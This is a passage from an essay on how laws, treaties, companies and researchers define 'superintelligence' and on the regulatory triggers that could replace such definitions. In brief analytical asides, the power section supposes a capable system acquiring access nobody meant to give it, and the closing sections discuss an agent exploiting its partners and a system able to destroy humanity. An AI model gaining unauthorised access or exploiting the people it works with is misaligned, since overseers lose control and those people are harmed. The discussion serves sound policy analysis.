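This bar is much lower than the others. "Match" and "most" describe what many researchers call AGI, and the bill does not state which humans it means. The million-copy system would easily meet the performance requirement, but its legal status as a superintelligence would depend on its autonomy and its capacity to change itself, which most of the research definitions ignore. The third characteristic is the hardest to assess. Almost any system that writes software could "plausibly" help to rewrite itself, so findings might vary widely with how strictly a regulator reads the bill.

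The bill's main duties do not depend on the definition of superintelligence. Developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The definition matters later, when the department would propose ways for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

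A regulator can apply a computing threshold in advance. A developer with 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would know before starting that it would cross 10^26 operations after about 29 days. But the amount of computing is a weak indicator of a model's ability. According to Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 4 × 10^24 in three years, and its developer would escape the rule. Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover more and more ordinary models.

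*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines ASI by what it could do to people. To qualify, a system's cognitive performance must be superhuman enough for it to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the treaty's computing limits without authorisation is trying to create ASI. This is enforceable, but enforcement depends entirely on the limits, and the definition only explains why they exist.

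The scope of the AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 also depends on how "superintelligence" is defined. If the word refers to the group's own definition of ASI, a machine as good as the top expert in every field could arrive years earlier without breaching the plan's delay.

A sensible law would separate the definition of superintelligence from the triggers for legal duties. The definition can state the outcome that the law is meant to prevent or prepare for. The duties can start well before that outcome, based on measurable triggers such as computing power, results on specified tests or the speed at which AI is automating AI research. None of these triggers shows that a system is superintelligent, so the law would need a procedure for revising them.

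### Companies and politicians

Companies use the word "superintelligence" much more loosely. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that developing superintelligence was now in sight and described an assistant that would help people achieve their goals and be better friends. He contrasted this with using superintelligence to automate all valuable work. The letter discusses who would have the technology and what they would do with it, but not whether the assistant has to outperform a cardiologist, a company or anyone else. A very useful assistant well below human expert level could therefore be called superintelligence.

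Microsoft's term is "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI division, used it in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) for advanced AI that always works in the service of people and would "tend towards the domain specific". Genewein and colleagues would call much of this superhuman narrow AI. Suleyman prefers it for safety reasons, since a system confined to medicine is easier to contain than one that can do anything. But this preference conflicts with the definition of superintelligence, which uses breadth to distinguish it from narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

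The choice of comparison can also make a medical product look better. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025), Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system solved up to 85.5 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, while 21 doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, averaged about 20 per cent. The result is impressive, but a hospital department would be a better comparison for a claim of superintelligence.

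President Donald Trump has applied the term "superintelligence" to AI in general. In October 2026 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported that month. In this usage, superintelligence already exists and includes chatbots, so banning it would be absurd, and promising to lead the world in it would mean little more than promising to lead in AI.

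Loose use of the term "superintelligence" causes practical problems in laws and contracts. A company that has sold an assistant as superintelligence will find it awkward to argue that a statute on superintelligence does not cover the product, and a company that wants to avoid the statute can rename its product. Legislators can prevent both problems by writing the criteria into the statute and applying them regardless of what a product is called.

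### Power, intelligence and tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that comparisons of intelligence focus on the wrong property, because what people hope for or fear from superintelligence is power, the capacity to change the world. Power depends on what people connect a system to and permit it to do, which a definition based on ability leaves out. A mediocre program in charge of an electricity grid can black out a city, but even a brilliant trading program cannot buy shares without an account.

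Their second argument is that the human side of the comparison can change. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago but can do vastly more, because they have better tools and institutions. AI is another such tool. If people keep getting more capable by using it, a machine that outperforms unaided humans may not outperform people who work with AI.

For example, they do not expect AI to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, particularly if the trained people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such tasks comes from the world's unpredictability, which extra intelligence cannot remove. If they are right, a definition that requires superhuman results on virtually all tasks may be impossible to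 meet in full.

Genewein and colleagues accept the point about tools, so they limit the experts to 2010 technology. This gives forecasters a fixed target but does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who care about who will be in control in the future, given the tools people have by then. The obsolescence test answers them better because it lets people use every tool available. But correspondence chess suggests that a tool eventually stops raising its user's ability.

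Power also cannot be completely separated from intelligence. A system that was better than any company at making money, finding security flaws and negotiating could acquire access that nobody had meant to give it. Its owners might also willingly give it more access, because a firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose to faster rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation, liability and the slow pace of organisational change to limit this, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Whether they are right depends on how institutions behave, which a definition of superintelligence cannot settle.

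The two camps are closer on the definition than their titles suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen soon.

Their objection is strongest as advice to regulators, because an inspector can find out today which systems control power stations or bank accounts without deciding how intelligent those systems are. It is weaker as a reason to stop defining superintelligence, because before allowing a system to be connected, the inspector would want to know what it could do once connected.

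### Superintelligence that does not cooperate

A machine could also excel at every task in a test and still do badly among people and other machines. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe superintelligence as "an extremely capable task solver". They argue that current research trains agents to treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback, and that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to cooperate. Once developers release such a system, people and other machines respond to it, and the world stops resembling the system's training data.

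Suppose, for example, that 1,000 drivers can take a main road, which always takes 25 minutes, or a back road, which takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 50 drivers on it. In the past, 250 drivers used the back road, so it took 15 minutes. A navigation program that learned from those records would recommend the back road to everyone, and the journey would then take 30 minutes. Each recommendation was correct on the old data, but the data no longer applied once everyone followed the recommendations. Trivedi and colleagues call this the self-undermining property of unilateral optimisation.

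They do not think adding cooperation to the list of tasks would fix it. They describe cooperation as the process by which parties who depend on one another settle on one of the possible stable arrangements, as a country settles on driving on the left or the right. They want researchers to test systems against partners who adapt, treat institutions as part of the design, and preserve people's ability to make their own choices.

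Genewein and colleagues reply that the set of all computable tasks already includes changing environments and cooperation, so in principle an agent that maximises its Legg-Hutter score does not become a solipsistic superintelligence. They concede that in practice, building a highly cooperative superintelligence will probably take training and evaluation well beyond today's mostly static tests. Joel Leibo co-wrote both papers, which may explain why the disagreement is mild.

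The reply is right about the range of tasks, but the set excludes tasks whose partner is another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. The score also counts only the agent's own reward. An agent with a high score can cooperate when that increases its reward and exploit its partners when that increases its reward more, so the score measures the ability to cooperate but not the inclination.

The definition of ASI by comparison with expert groups is somewhat more demanding here, because human activity includes negotiating treaties, running schools and keeping a business partner for twenty years. A machine that drove away everyone it dealt with would do worse than a competent organisation at all of these. An examiner would notice this only if the test lasted long enough for the machine's partners to react.
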